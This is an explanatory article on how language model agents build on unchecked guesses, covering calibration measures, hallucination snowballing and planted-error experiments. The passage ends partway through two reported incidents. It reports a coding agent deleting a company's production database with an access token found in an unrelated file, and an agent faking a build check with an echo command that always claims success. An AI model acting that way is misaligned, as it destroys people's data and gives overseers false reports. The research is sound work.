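# Do language model agents treat uncertain intermediate conclusions as settled facts during long tasks?

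## What it means to treat a guess as a fact

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, a system that generates text, works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a command line or a search engine and reading their results. Developers use agents to repair software, search the web and handle customer requests, and one task can take hundreds of steps. An agent draws many intermediate conclusions, such as why a test failed, what the user meant or whether a command worked, and uses them as premises in later steps. Some of these conclusions rest on good evidence and some are guesses, and an agent may build on a guess as though it had confirmed it.

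Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that exports daily sales reports. One test fails because a report that should be dated 4 March is dated 3 March. The agent writes that the cause is probably the server's time-zone setting. That is a sensible guess, but the test data could also be wrong, or the program could be exporting yesterday's file.

### The agent loop

Most agents work in a loop of reasoning, action and observation. The best-known early version is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model writes free-form "thoughts" between its actions. An action, such as a search, reaches outside the model and returns an observation, while a thought only adds to the context, the text the model can read at the next step.

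*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold (the software around the model that supplies its prompts and tools) sends the model a prompt, and the model either writes a final message or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the model's reasoning, the request and the tool's output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one until the text outgrows the space available. Compaction then replaces the text with a shorter version, which can leave out doubts that the original expressed.

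So when the model writes "probably the time-zone setting" at step 4, it reads those words at step 5 along with the error log. Codex labels reasoning and tool output differently, but only the word "probably" indicates how much evidence supports the guess.

The loop can correct guesses as well as preserve them. Yao and colleagues inspected correct answers to questions that needed several Wikipedia passages. They found that 6% of those from the full loop relied on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% of those from a model that reasoned without looking anything up. They also found that the model sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, a failure specific to the loop.

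### Being wrong and being too sure

If the time-zone guess is false, an agent that holds it tentatively and tests it first loses only a minute. An agent can also be too confident in a true conclusion. If the time zone really is the cause, but the agent rewrote four files without checking, it was lucky, and the same habit will do damage in other runs. Researchers can therefore learn little about overconfidence from one run. They collect many conclusions, each with a confidence attached, and compare them with the outcomes.

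Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that claims held at 70% are right about 70% of the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a forecaster who gives every claim the same probability, equal to the overall success rate, is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in finding the bad claims. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. A stated probability of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

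AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, an agent that claimed 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would get a perfect AUROC while being wildly overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower AUROCs, from 0.523 to 0.685, for predicting success on simulated customer-service tasks from the average confidence that two models stated during them.

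### What a model represents, states and does

Saying that the agent "believes" its time-zone guess could mean three things. The first is what the model represents internally, which is the information in the numerical activations of its network. Researchers try to read this information with a probe, a small statistical model that learns to predict some fact from those numbers. The second is stated confidence, or how sure the model says it is, in words or as a probability. The third is reliance, or how far later steps act as if the conclusion were true, whatever confidence the model stated. These can differ within a single run. The activations might carry information that favours the bad-test-data explanation, while the agent writes "probably the time zone" and then relies fully on that guess, editing time-zone code in four files without ever opening the test data.

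In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured what models represent internally, what they say and how they act in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's private card or fixed strategy. They trained probes to read the hidden facts from the activations of three open models, and also asked the models directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four out of five comparisons. The models' actions reflected the hidden facts less well than either the probes or the answers did. In repeated two-player games, playing the best move given the probe's reading would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games.

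The word "belief" needs qualifying here, because a probe can show that information is extractable from the model's activations without showing that the model uses it. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, play changed in the expected direction in only around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The payoff result still holds, since it requires only that the information is present and that the model plays worse than it could.

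In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. For ratings on a labelled scale, the median difference in AUROC was 0.13 across four models and two question sets. For the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, it was 0.018. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a report of readiness to commit. The experiment did not cover long tasks, but if the finding carries over to them, "90% sure" in an agent's notes is better evidence of what the agent will do next than of whether the agent is right.

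### Three signs in the record

When an agent starts treating a guess as a fact, it leaves signs in its trajectory, which is the full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one run. Most people who run agents can see the trajectory but not the model's activations.

The agent may repeat the guess without its qualifier. For example, it might write "probably the time-zone setting" at step 4, "since the time-zone setting is wrong" at step 9, and label its work "fix time-zone bug" at step 20. If the agent ran the test under the correct time zone between steps 4 and 9 and the test passed, it was right to drop "probably". If it only edited files between those steps, it had no new evidence to justify dropping the word.

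The agent may also fail to check a guess when a check would take seconds, such as running one test with the time zone fixed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 trajectories from agents working on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and they describe several failures of this kind. In one, a shell command fails for lack of permission, and the agent misses the error and issues further commands that depend on the first having worked. Another agent assumes that the user owns certain files and never reads the ownership data. A third assumes that every database table has a "created_at" column. One short command would have settled each of these questions. Most of the failures in the study, though, were errors during execution, notably planning errors, while false assumptions, forgotten instructions and memory limits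 together made up 27.5%. The categories can overlap in one run, so some bad plans may have rested on an unchecked assumption.

The remaining sign is that the agent keeps the guess after contrary evidence. For example, it corrects the time zone, sees the test fail with the same wrong date, and writes a second time-zone fix. A gradual version of this appears in the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied. They compared each shift in a model's belief about its opponent with the shift prescribed by Bayes' rule. The prescribed shift depends on how much more likely the opponent's latest move is under one hypothesis than under the other. For Llama 3.1 70B, early shifts in the internal belief were about the right size and later ones were too small. Across the models, the correlation between actual and prescribed shifts fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the simplest games, and by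 turn 3 in the poker and hidden-identity games. A model whose belief shifts too little can still give up a guess late in a task, but it needs more contrary evidence than it would have needed at the start.

### Inherited doubt

A guess passes its uncertainty on to whatever the agent builds on it, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let the first conclusion, that the time zone is the cause, have probability 0.7. From it the agent infers that the fault lies in the scheduler's settings file, and from that, that last month's reports also carry wrong dates. Suppose each later conclusion is right with probability 0.9 if its predecessor was right and 0.1 if its predecessor was wrong. Then:

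- second conclusion: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66
- third conclusion: 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.628

An agent that treats each preceding conclusion as settled reports 0.9 every time. Each inference looks sound to the agent, but the true probability falls towards 0.5, reaching 0.527 by the tenth conclusion. By the third conclusion, reporting 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.308, against 0.234 for the correct 0.628. Even reporting 0.5, which expresses total ignorance, would score better, at 0.25.

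The mistakes also tend to occur together. All three conclusions are right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567, and all three are wrong with probability 0.243. Multiplying the three separate probabilities, 0.7, 0.66 and 0.628, would put the chance of a clean run at only 0.29. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin flip, each succeeding with probability 0.5. The run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but always fails if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Good calibration at each step therefore does not determine the reliability of the run. The calculation above may also underestimate later errors, because it holds the 0.9 and 0.1 constant, whereas errors already in the context can raise the rate of later ones.

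Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, studied the same problem in army analysts, whose conclusions at one stage became the data for the next. They warned that confidence in a conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the weakest step. This limit applies when all the support for the conclusion comes through the chain. A conclusion that also has support of its own can be more probable. For example, if the second conclusion above were right half the time even when the first was wrong, its probability would be 0.78.

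People also treat guesses as facts. In *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015), participants rated one explanation of some facts about 66% likely and its rival about 34%, then estimated the chance of a further event. Making the event more likely under the favoured explanation raised their estimates from 60 to 71 out of 100. Making it more likely under the rival left their estimates at 59, as if they were certain of the favoured explanation. People could combine the probabilities correctly when the experimenters supplied all of them.

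### When a working assumption is legitimate

An agent that tried to verify everything would never finish. Let *p* be the probability that a conclusion is right, and *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong. Suppose a check always gives the correct result in time to avoid the loss, and let *c* be the effort it takes, measured in the same units as *L*. Acting without checking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, while checking always takes *c*, so the agent should check when (1 − *p*)*L* exceeds *c*.

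If the time-zone guess has probability *p* = 0.7 of being right, a check takes one minute and a wrong repair wastes 40, then the expected loss from skipping the check is 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes, so the agent should check. At *p* = 0.98 the expected loss falls to 0.8 minutes, and going ahead is the better choice. The agent is then making a working assumption, which is fine as long as the 0.98 is accurate and the agent remembers that it has not checked. The better choice can change during the task, because a wrong guess can waste more time when more work depends on it. If the next step is a rewrite of six modules that would waste 240 minutes, the same 2% doubt carries an expected loss of 4.8 minutes, and the agent should check.

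*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of trade. In its simplest task, one of several boxes holds a prize, and each look inside a box multiplies the eventual reward by a discount. The best policy is to commit to a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds the discount. With a discount of 0.9, an agent whose best guess has a probability of 0.7 should look first. Even a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, could follow this policy when the prompt listed the probabilities. In a coding task, the agent had to infer a data file's format from its name and could test its inference at a penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce the best behaviour there, but putting estimated probabilities in the prompt helped. It seems that the models could do the reasoning but did not reliably come up with usable probabilities on their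 own.

Even with a usable *p*, a model may not act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. With a penalty of 10, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only above 91% confidence; with a penalty of 100, only above 99%. The models still answered almost every question, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. On a very hard exam, abstaining whenever GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was below the threshold would have cut its average loss from 0.537 to 0.087, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

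This is consistent with Kumaran's result, because a model can withhold the answers it is least sure of and still fail to require more confidence when mistakes would do more harm. Abstaining from an exam question differs from running a test to check a guess, but if the same failure carries over, an agent would check its time-zone guess no more carefully before overwriting a year of sales records than before editing a comment.

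## Models that build on their own earlier errors

When an agent makes a false guess, the work it builds on that guess is wasted. Having the guess in its context may also lead the model to make other false statements that it would not otherwise have made. Researchers first measured this effect in short question-answering tests and later in long mechanical tasks where every step is easy.

### Wrong answers with false explanations

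Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions to test ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. In the first set, the models had to decide whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. In the second, they had to decide whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In the third, they were given twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and had to decide whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. Because the right answer was the same for every question in a set, a model that answered wrongly had to support its answer with a specific false claim, such as a false factorisation or a nonexistent flight.

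ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and explained afterwards. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and they justified every wrong answer. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked about each false claim by itself, such as whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They named the effect hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

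If the models had lacked the knowledge, they should have repeated the false claims in the new session. Zhang and colleagues propose that the opening "No" is partly a guess, because testing for primality or tracing a route takes many steps in sequence, and a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it produces its next word. They propose that once "No" is in the context, the model goes on to give reasons for it because it was trained to write text that fits what came before.

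On this account the first error comes from a lack of ability and the second from over-commitment. In the new session GPT-4 could tell that its supporting claim was false, but that doesn't show it knew 9677 was prime. The check is also weak for the prime numbers, because the right reply to every follow-up question was "no", so a model biased towards "no" would have seemed to recognise its errors. Such a bias can't explain ChatGPT's results, since it rejected only 37% of its false factorisations, but it might explain why GPT-4 rejected 92.5%.

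Telling the models to think step by step before answering cut the average error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Snowballing became rarer but did not stop, as GPT-4 could still reject the false claim behind 55 of its 58 remaining errors. In one answer, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then included the invented flight in the traveller's route. This error is closer to what an agent does because the false premise is a step in the reasoning rather than an answer given before any reasoning.

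### Do larger models snowball faster?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested eleven open models from three families, ranging in size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models wrote long factual answers with reasoning mode off. A Claude model with web search split each answer into single claims and marked each one as supported or unsupported.

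The snowballing measure asks how much more often a claim is unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported too. Obscure topics would produce runs of false claims without any snowballing, so Chakrabarti also calculated the measure using only answers that contained both kinds of claim. For four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, the results were:

| Model size | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
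|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Larger models make fewer errors after both true and false claims, but the ratio between the two error rates rises with size. Chakrabarti concludes that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models, which is true only in a relative sense. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference between the two rates hardly changes in percentage points, and the ratio grows because the error rate after a true claim falls. If each claim depended only on the one before it, a false claim would start a run of five false claims on average in the smallest model (1 / 0.20) and two in the largest (1 / 0.50).

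Chakrabarti's other measure, the rise in unsupported claims from the start of an answer to its end, needs the same care. On one set of general questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% to about 72%, a relative increase of 14%. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The larger model's rate also rose more in percentage points (17 against 9), but that model was still the most accurate of the eleven at the end of its answers. Within the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model had the largest rise in percentage points, about 23.

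This evidence doesn't establish that the first false claim caused the next one. Neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure detail, even on a topic the model mostly knows, so both may be false for the same reason. Writers also tend to put the best-known facts first, which may make later claims harder to get right. Chakrabarti tested an intervention in which a larger model of the same family adjusted the smaller model's word probabilities between one false claim and the next. The larger model lowered the probabilities of words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, while holding their average disagreement constant. This prevented between 21% and 60% of the second false claims. However, Chakrabarti had selected cases where the second claim was false in the original run, so almost any change to the text could have turned some of them true. The intervention also left the first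 false claim in place, so it shows that a stronger model's help reduces later errors but provides little evidence about the first error's effect.

The study also measured entropy, which bears on how a model's uncertainty about a guess disappears. Entropy is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it jumped from 0.57 to 1.39 at the start of the first unsupported claim, then fell to 0.63, with most of the drop coming within a single token (a word or piece of a word). Once the model has picked a word, the context contains that word but not the alternatives. High entropy alone is a poor sign of an unsupported claim, since entropy rises wherever several continuations are plausible, including true ones.

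### The independent-error baseline

To tell whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, we need to compare its results with what we would expect if they didn't. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, its chance of getting all *N* steps right is *p*<sup>N</sup>. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is about 37%.

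By the same formula, the chance of a flawless run falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. It drops below one half at 69 steps if accuracy per step is 99%, and at 693 steps if accuracy is 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible.

Real runs can do better or worse than this. They do better if the agent repairs its mistakes. If an agent with no uncorrected errors has a 1% chance of making one at each step, and then a 10% chance at each later step of fixing it, the agent would be free of uncorrected errors about 91% of the time over a very long run. With a 1% chance of a fix, that would drop to 50%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a somewhat more detailed model of this kind and concludes that success over a long run depends mainly on how fast the agent detects and recovers from errors.

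Runs do worse if the error rate rises as they go on. If the rate per step rises steadily from 1% at the start to 2% at step 100, the chance of 100 correct steps is 22%, compared with 37% if it stays at 1%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models errors with a rate that grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, and reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

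A correlation like that is hard to interpret, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that errors are not randomly assigned to runs. Hard tasks produce more errors throughout, so one error would predict another even if neither affected the other. Experimenters therefore have to insert an error deliberately to measure its effect.

### Running sums with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

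The researchers first ran the task without interference on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, that would mean a per-step accuracy of about 95.5% or less, well below the model's first-step accuracy. Accuracy on individual turns in fact fell as the run went on.

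Models might become less accurate over a long task because they handle long contexts badly whatever is in them, or because seeing their earlier mistakes leads them to make more. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A history with no errors shows the effect of length alone. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, with length unchanged, they call the additional loss self-conditioning.

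Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it dropped further as the planted error rate rose. Larger models had much less trouble with length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still lost accuracy consistently as the error rate rose.

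Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering (thinking mode), however, were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a clean one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue the pattern of earlier text. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh each turn without referring back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. In that experiment, the earlier reasoning stayed in the context, including its errors.

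So the thinking models may have been unaffected by earlier errors because they ignored their earlier answers. This works for a running sum, since the dictionary and the list of words are still in the context and the model can recompute the sum from the start. An agent on a long task can't recheck everything, so it has to rely on some of its earlier conclusions, and this experiment does not show how well thinking models choose which ones.

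The other fixes Sinha and colleagues tried fit this reading. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, because the task needs nothing older than the last total. When told to recheck their previous total at each turn, Gemma3 models improved early on but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

To see whether agents have the same problem, the researchers read annotated failures from three benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world). They counted cases where an agent kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its progress based on its own earlier output. The figures are rough, and the researchers warn that judging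 whether a step was correct in such tasks is partly subjective.

### Tests on newer models

Later experiments have changed the task along with the models, so they test the general idea more than the running-sum result itself.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven reasoning models on problems in maths, science, code and puzzles. The models saw each problem either alone or with one or two wrong draft solutions and instructions to verify them first. Open models wrote the drafts, so the errors were realistic but mostly not the tested model's own. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, a single wrong draft cut the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%, and that of Qwen3-32B from 65% to 41%. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. One draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points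 on any of the four competition sets.

The Qwen3-32B result shows that reasoning before answering does not always protect a model. The running-sum task probably differs because a model can work out the sum without looking at the old totals, whereas a model told to verify a draft has to engage with an argument about the problem it is solving. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may have been robust partly because weaker models wrote the drafts, which would make the errors easier to see.

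Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, inserted wrong answers into ordinary conversations, either as a suggestion from the user or as the model's own earlier replies, and nobody in the conversation objected. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed 38% worse on spatial maths problems and 40% worse on coding problems. As the number of repeated mistakes grew from one to five, performance dropped by at least another 14%. When smaller open models answered multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell even though the planted answer was a wrong option picked at random, so the errors did not have to be tempting to do harm. Training reduced the effect. After reinforcement learning on conversations with planted errors, models did 43% to 60% better in bad contexts than after the same training without those errors.

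*LongDS-Bench* (2026) classifies agents' failures in long data-analysis sessions. Errors specific to long sessions made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. Cascades, in which a wrong intermediate result spreads to later turns, were the largest group of these errors. Forgetting earlier information was less common. A cascade can occur without self-conditioning, however. If an agent filters a table wrongly at turn 3, the average it computes from that table at turn 10 will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

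There is also evidence that models can stay accurate over long chains of dependent steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a checksum that changes completely if one bit is wrong, over 196 steps, with each tool call depending on earlier ones. The paper presents the result as a challenge to pessimism about compounding errors and self-conditioning.

### What size changes

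Chakrabarti reports that reliability gets worse as models grow, while Sinha and colleagues report that larger models can carry out much longer tasks. Their data are compatible. In both studies, larger models made fewer errors overall but remained more error-prone after earlier errors than after a clean record. The conclusions differ because Sinha and colleagues measure accuracy itself, while Chakrabarti divides one error rate by another, and that ratio can grow even when both rates fall.

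Sinha and colleagues planted the errors, so they can conclude that the errors caused the loss, but only in an artificial task. Chakrabarti observed free writing, which is more natural but doesn't establish the cause. Chakrabarti ran all the models with reasoning switched off, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that larger models also lasted longer when they reasoned first.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models that reason before answering. Among these, a larger parameter count reduced the harm from a wrong draft much more in some model families than in others. On the 2024 AIME problems, one wrong draft lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 25 points and Qwen3-32B's by 24, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell by 23 and the smaller GPT-OSS model's by 34. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost far fewer points, which suggests that training matters at least as much as size. A larger model is still the better choice for an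 agent, because it makes fewer first errors.

### Belief or imitation?

Self-conditioning could occur because a model believes its earlier errors or because it imitates them. Language models learn to continue text in the same pattern, so in a transcript full of wrong sums, the most likely next sum may also be wrong. A model could continue that pattern without relying on any particular error.

The running-sum results favour imitation because Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the change from the previous total is right, even when that total was wrong. A model that trusted a wrong total and added the next number correctly would still be scored as correct, so the additional errors must have some other source.

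*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed a long series of records and numbered each one, making no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one of the model's past answers so that its count was ten too high. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the count was still exactly ten too high in all 20 runs, because the model kept correctly adding one to a wrong number. When Serval put the true count in front of every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

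This looks much more like an agent building on a false conclusion, and a measure of new errors per step would not detect it. Serval does not establish the mechanism, and even here "belief" may be too strong a word, since a model that was just continuing a number series would do the same.

In another test of the belief explanation, Cheng and colleagues told models that the earlier draft was wrong and warned them not to copy it. Accuracy on most benchmarks was still well below the level without a draft. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were still closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were. The draft still influenced some models after they had rejected it themselves. When GPT-OSS-20B had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it solved only 28.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 52% without a draft.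 This comparison is rough because the first figure covers only the runs with a correct verdict. But Nemotron models partly recovered after rejecting a draft, and sometimes did better than with none. An error can therefore affect a model's later reasoning even if the model doesn't accept it as true.

Imitation is also only part of the explanation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents in the middle of a task, edited the history or the state of the environment, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. In one grid-filling task, the earlier agent had saved a wrong value. When the researchers added a note to the history that named the mistake and gave the correct value, the new agent got 66% of the remaining squares right, compared with 51% with an empty note. When they instead rewrote the history so that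 the earlier agent seemed to have saved the right value, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

An agent that only copied values from its context should have benefited from both edits. The agent may use the history as a record of finished work, and so leave alone any square that is marked correct there. Or the models may give more weight to a user's message than to their own past actions. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the note and the rewritten history differ in both respects.

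A second task points more clearly to reliance. After the agent had made a change to a database, the researchers varied both the message it received and whether the change was really there. When the change was missing, agents completed 28% of tasks after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the change was present, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message. The success message helped or hurt depending on whether it was true, as we would expect if agents act on it. However, the two messages also differed in detail, and only the failure message stated outright that no data had changed.

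Trusting a tool's success message is reasonable, so this does not yet show an agent treating a guess as a fact. The unedited runs of the grid task come closer. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of them, and in 393 of those the environment held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved. The agent had concluded on its own that the value was right, and the tool's confirmation that it was saved was no evidence for that.

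Some evidence suggests that expressions of doubt in a model's context affect what it does next. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that inserting expressions of low confidence into the reasoning of four relatively small open models steered them away from wrong paths. Without the insertions, the models mostly failed to notice their errors while reasoning, and even when the error was pointed out, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. An agent may therefore be more likely to continue down a wrong path if a word like "probably" drops out of its context.

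The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Hiding earlier errors should help a model that is imitating them, as it did when Sinha and colleagues showed models only their latest turns. But it can make things worse for an agent that relies on its history to know what it has done, because the effects of the errors remain in the environment. For example, deleting the time-zone guess from the sales agent's context would leave four edited files and nothing to explain why they had changed.

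## Two data deletions that followed unchecked assumptions

Pakhomov and colleagues planted false success messages in test environments. Agents made similar mistakes with real data in two widely reported incidents. In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI seemed to have destroyed a product manager's files. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. Both owners appear to have their data back, although many reports still describe it as lost.

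### The folder that was not on the desktop

Gemini CLI is a coding agent that works through a computer's command line. Anuraag Gupta, who is not a developer, was trying it out on a Windows computer. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July 2025. Gupta described it in a post called *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, and the website frontpage carries a copy of a Hacker News thread in which readers quote the post and argue about it. Events seem to have run as follows:

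1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent could not rename a folder it was running in, so it decided to create the new folder first.
3. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The two dots stand for the parent folder, which should have been the desktop.
4. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. The files left but the subfolders stayed, so the agent tried to move those individually.
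5. Gupta saw no new folder on his desktop and asked the agent to undo the moves. It could not find the files, and wrote that it had lost them.

According to Gupta, as reported in WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), `mkdir` failed and the agent did not notice. If the destination doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command can treat it as a new name for the file. Each file would then be renamed "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrite the previous one, leaving only the last.

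This explanation is probably wrong. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and had done the analysis with AI help. According to Windows' built-in help text, which CodeProject reproduces, a user can give a new filename only when moving a single file. One commenter reports that with several files the command stops with an error. Microsoft documents that `move` prompts for confirmation before overwriting, unless run from a batch script (a file of stored commands). Overwriting should also have left one file with the new name on the desktop, but a commenter who went through the output found no sign of it.

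The last comment in the thread quotes a later message from Gupta saying he found the files in the root of his C: drive. He apologised for the alarm and wrote that the analysis by Gemini and Claude "really sent me down a bad rabbit hole". If the quotation is accurate, the agent deleted nothing. Another commenter had suggested that `mkdir` worked but that ".." pointed somewhere other than the desktop. That would fit where the files turned up, though nobody in the thread confirmed it.

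The agent did rely on a false conclusion, but perhaps not the one in the news reports. It acted as if the new folder was on the desktop. Later, when it could not find the files, it concluded that they were gone. In its apology, it wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", and then, without qualification, "I have lost your data." WinBuzzer dropped the "likely" and reported that "the folder was never created", although Gupta's analysis had added only a theory of how the loss could have happened.

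### Reading the state back

Gupta's advice is better than his diagnosis. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua quotes him as recommending that an agent follow every command that changes files with one that reads them back, such as `ls` or `dir`, which list a folder's contents.

The agent could have run `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` straight after `mkdir`. The listing would have failed if the folder did not exist, before the agent moved any files. If the folder existed in the wrong place, the listing would have succeeded, because it would have used the same misleading "..". But `dir` also prints the full path of the folder it lists, so the agent could still have found the mistake by comparing that path with the desktop's. It could also have moved one file and looked for it on the desktop before moving the rest.

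The agent saw only that the files had left the old folder. This would happen if the move had worked, but also if the files had overwritten one another or landed somewhere else. A check is useful only if it would give a different result when the assumption is false. One commenter in the frontpage thread posted an extreme example, in which a coding agent could not get a program to run properly and announced a "simple build verification". The verification was an `echo` command, which just prints the text it is given, so it would output "Built successfully!" whether or not the program worked.

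Gemini CLI may have been unable to check where the files had gone. It wrote that security constraints kept it from searching outside the project folder, although its commands had apparently just put files there. An agent that can write to a location but not read it should ask the user to check before it continues, and Gupta could have done so by looking at his desktop.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

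PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it found that some login details did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

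To do that, it needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the company instructions. In nine seconds, the request deleted the volume that held the production database, the live data customers depend on.

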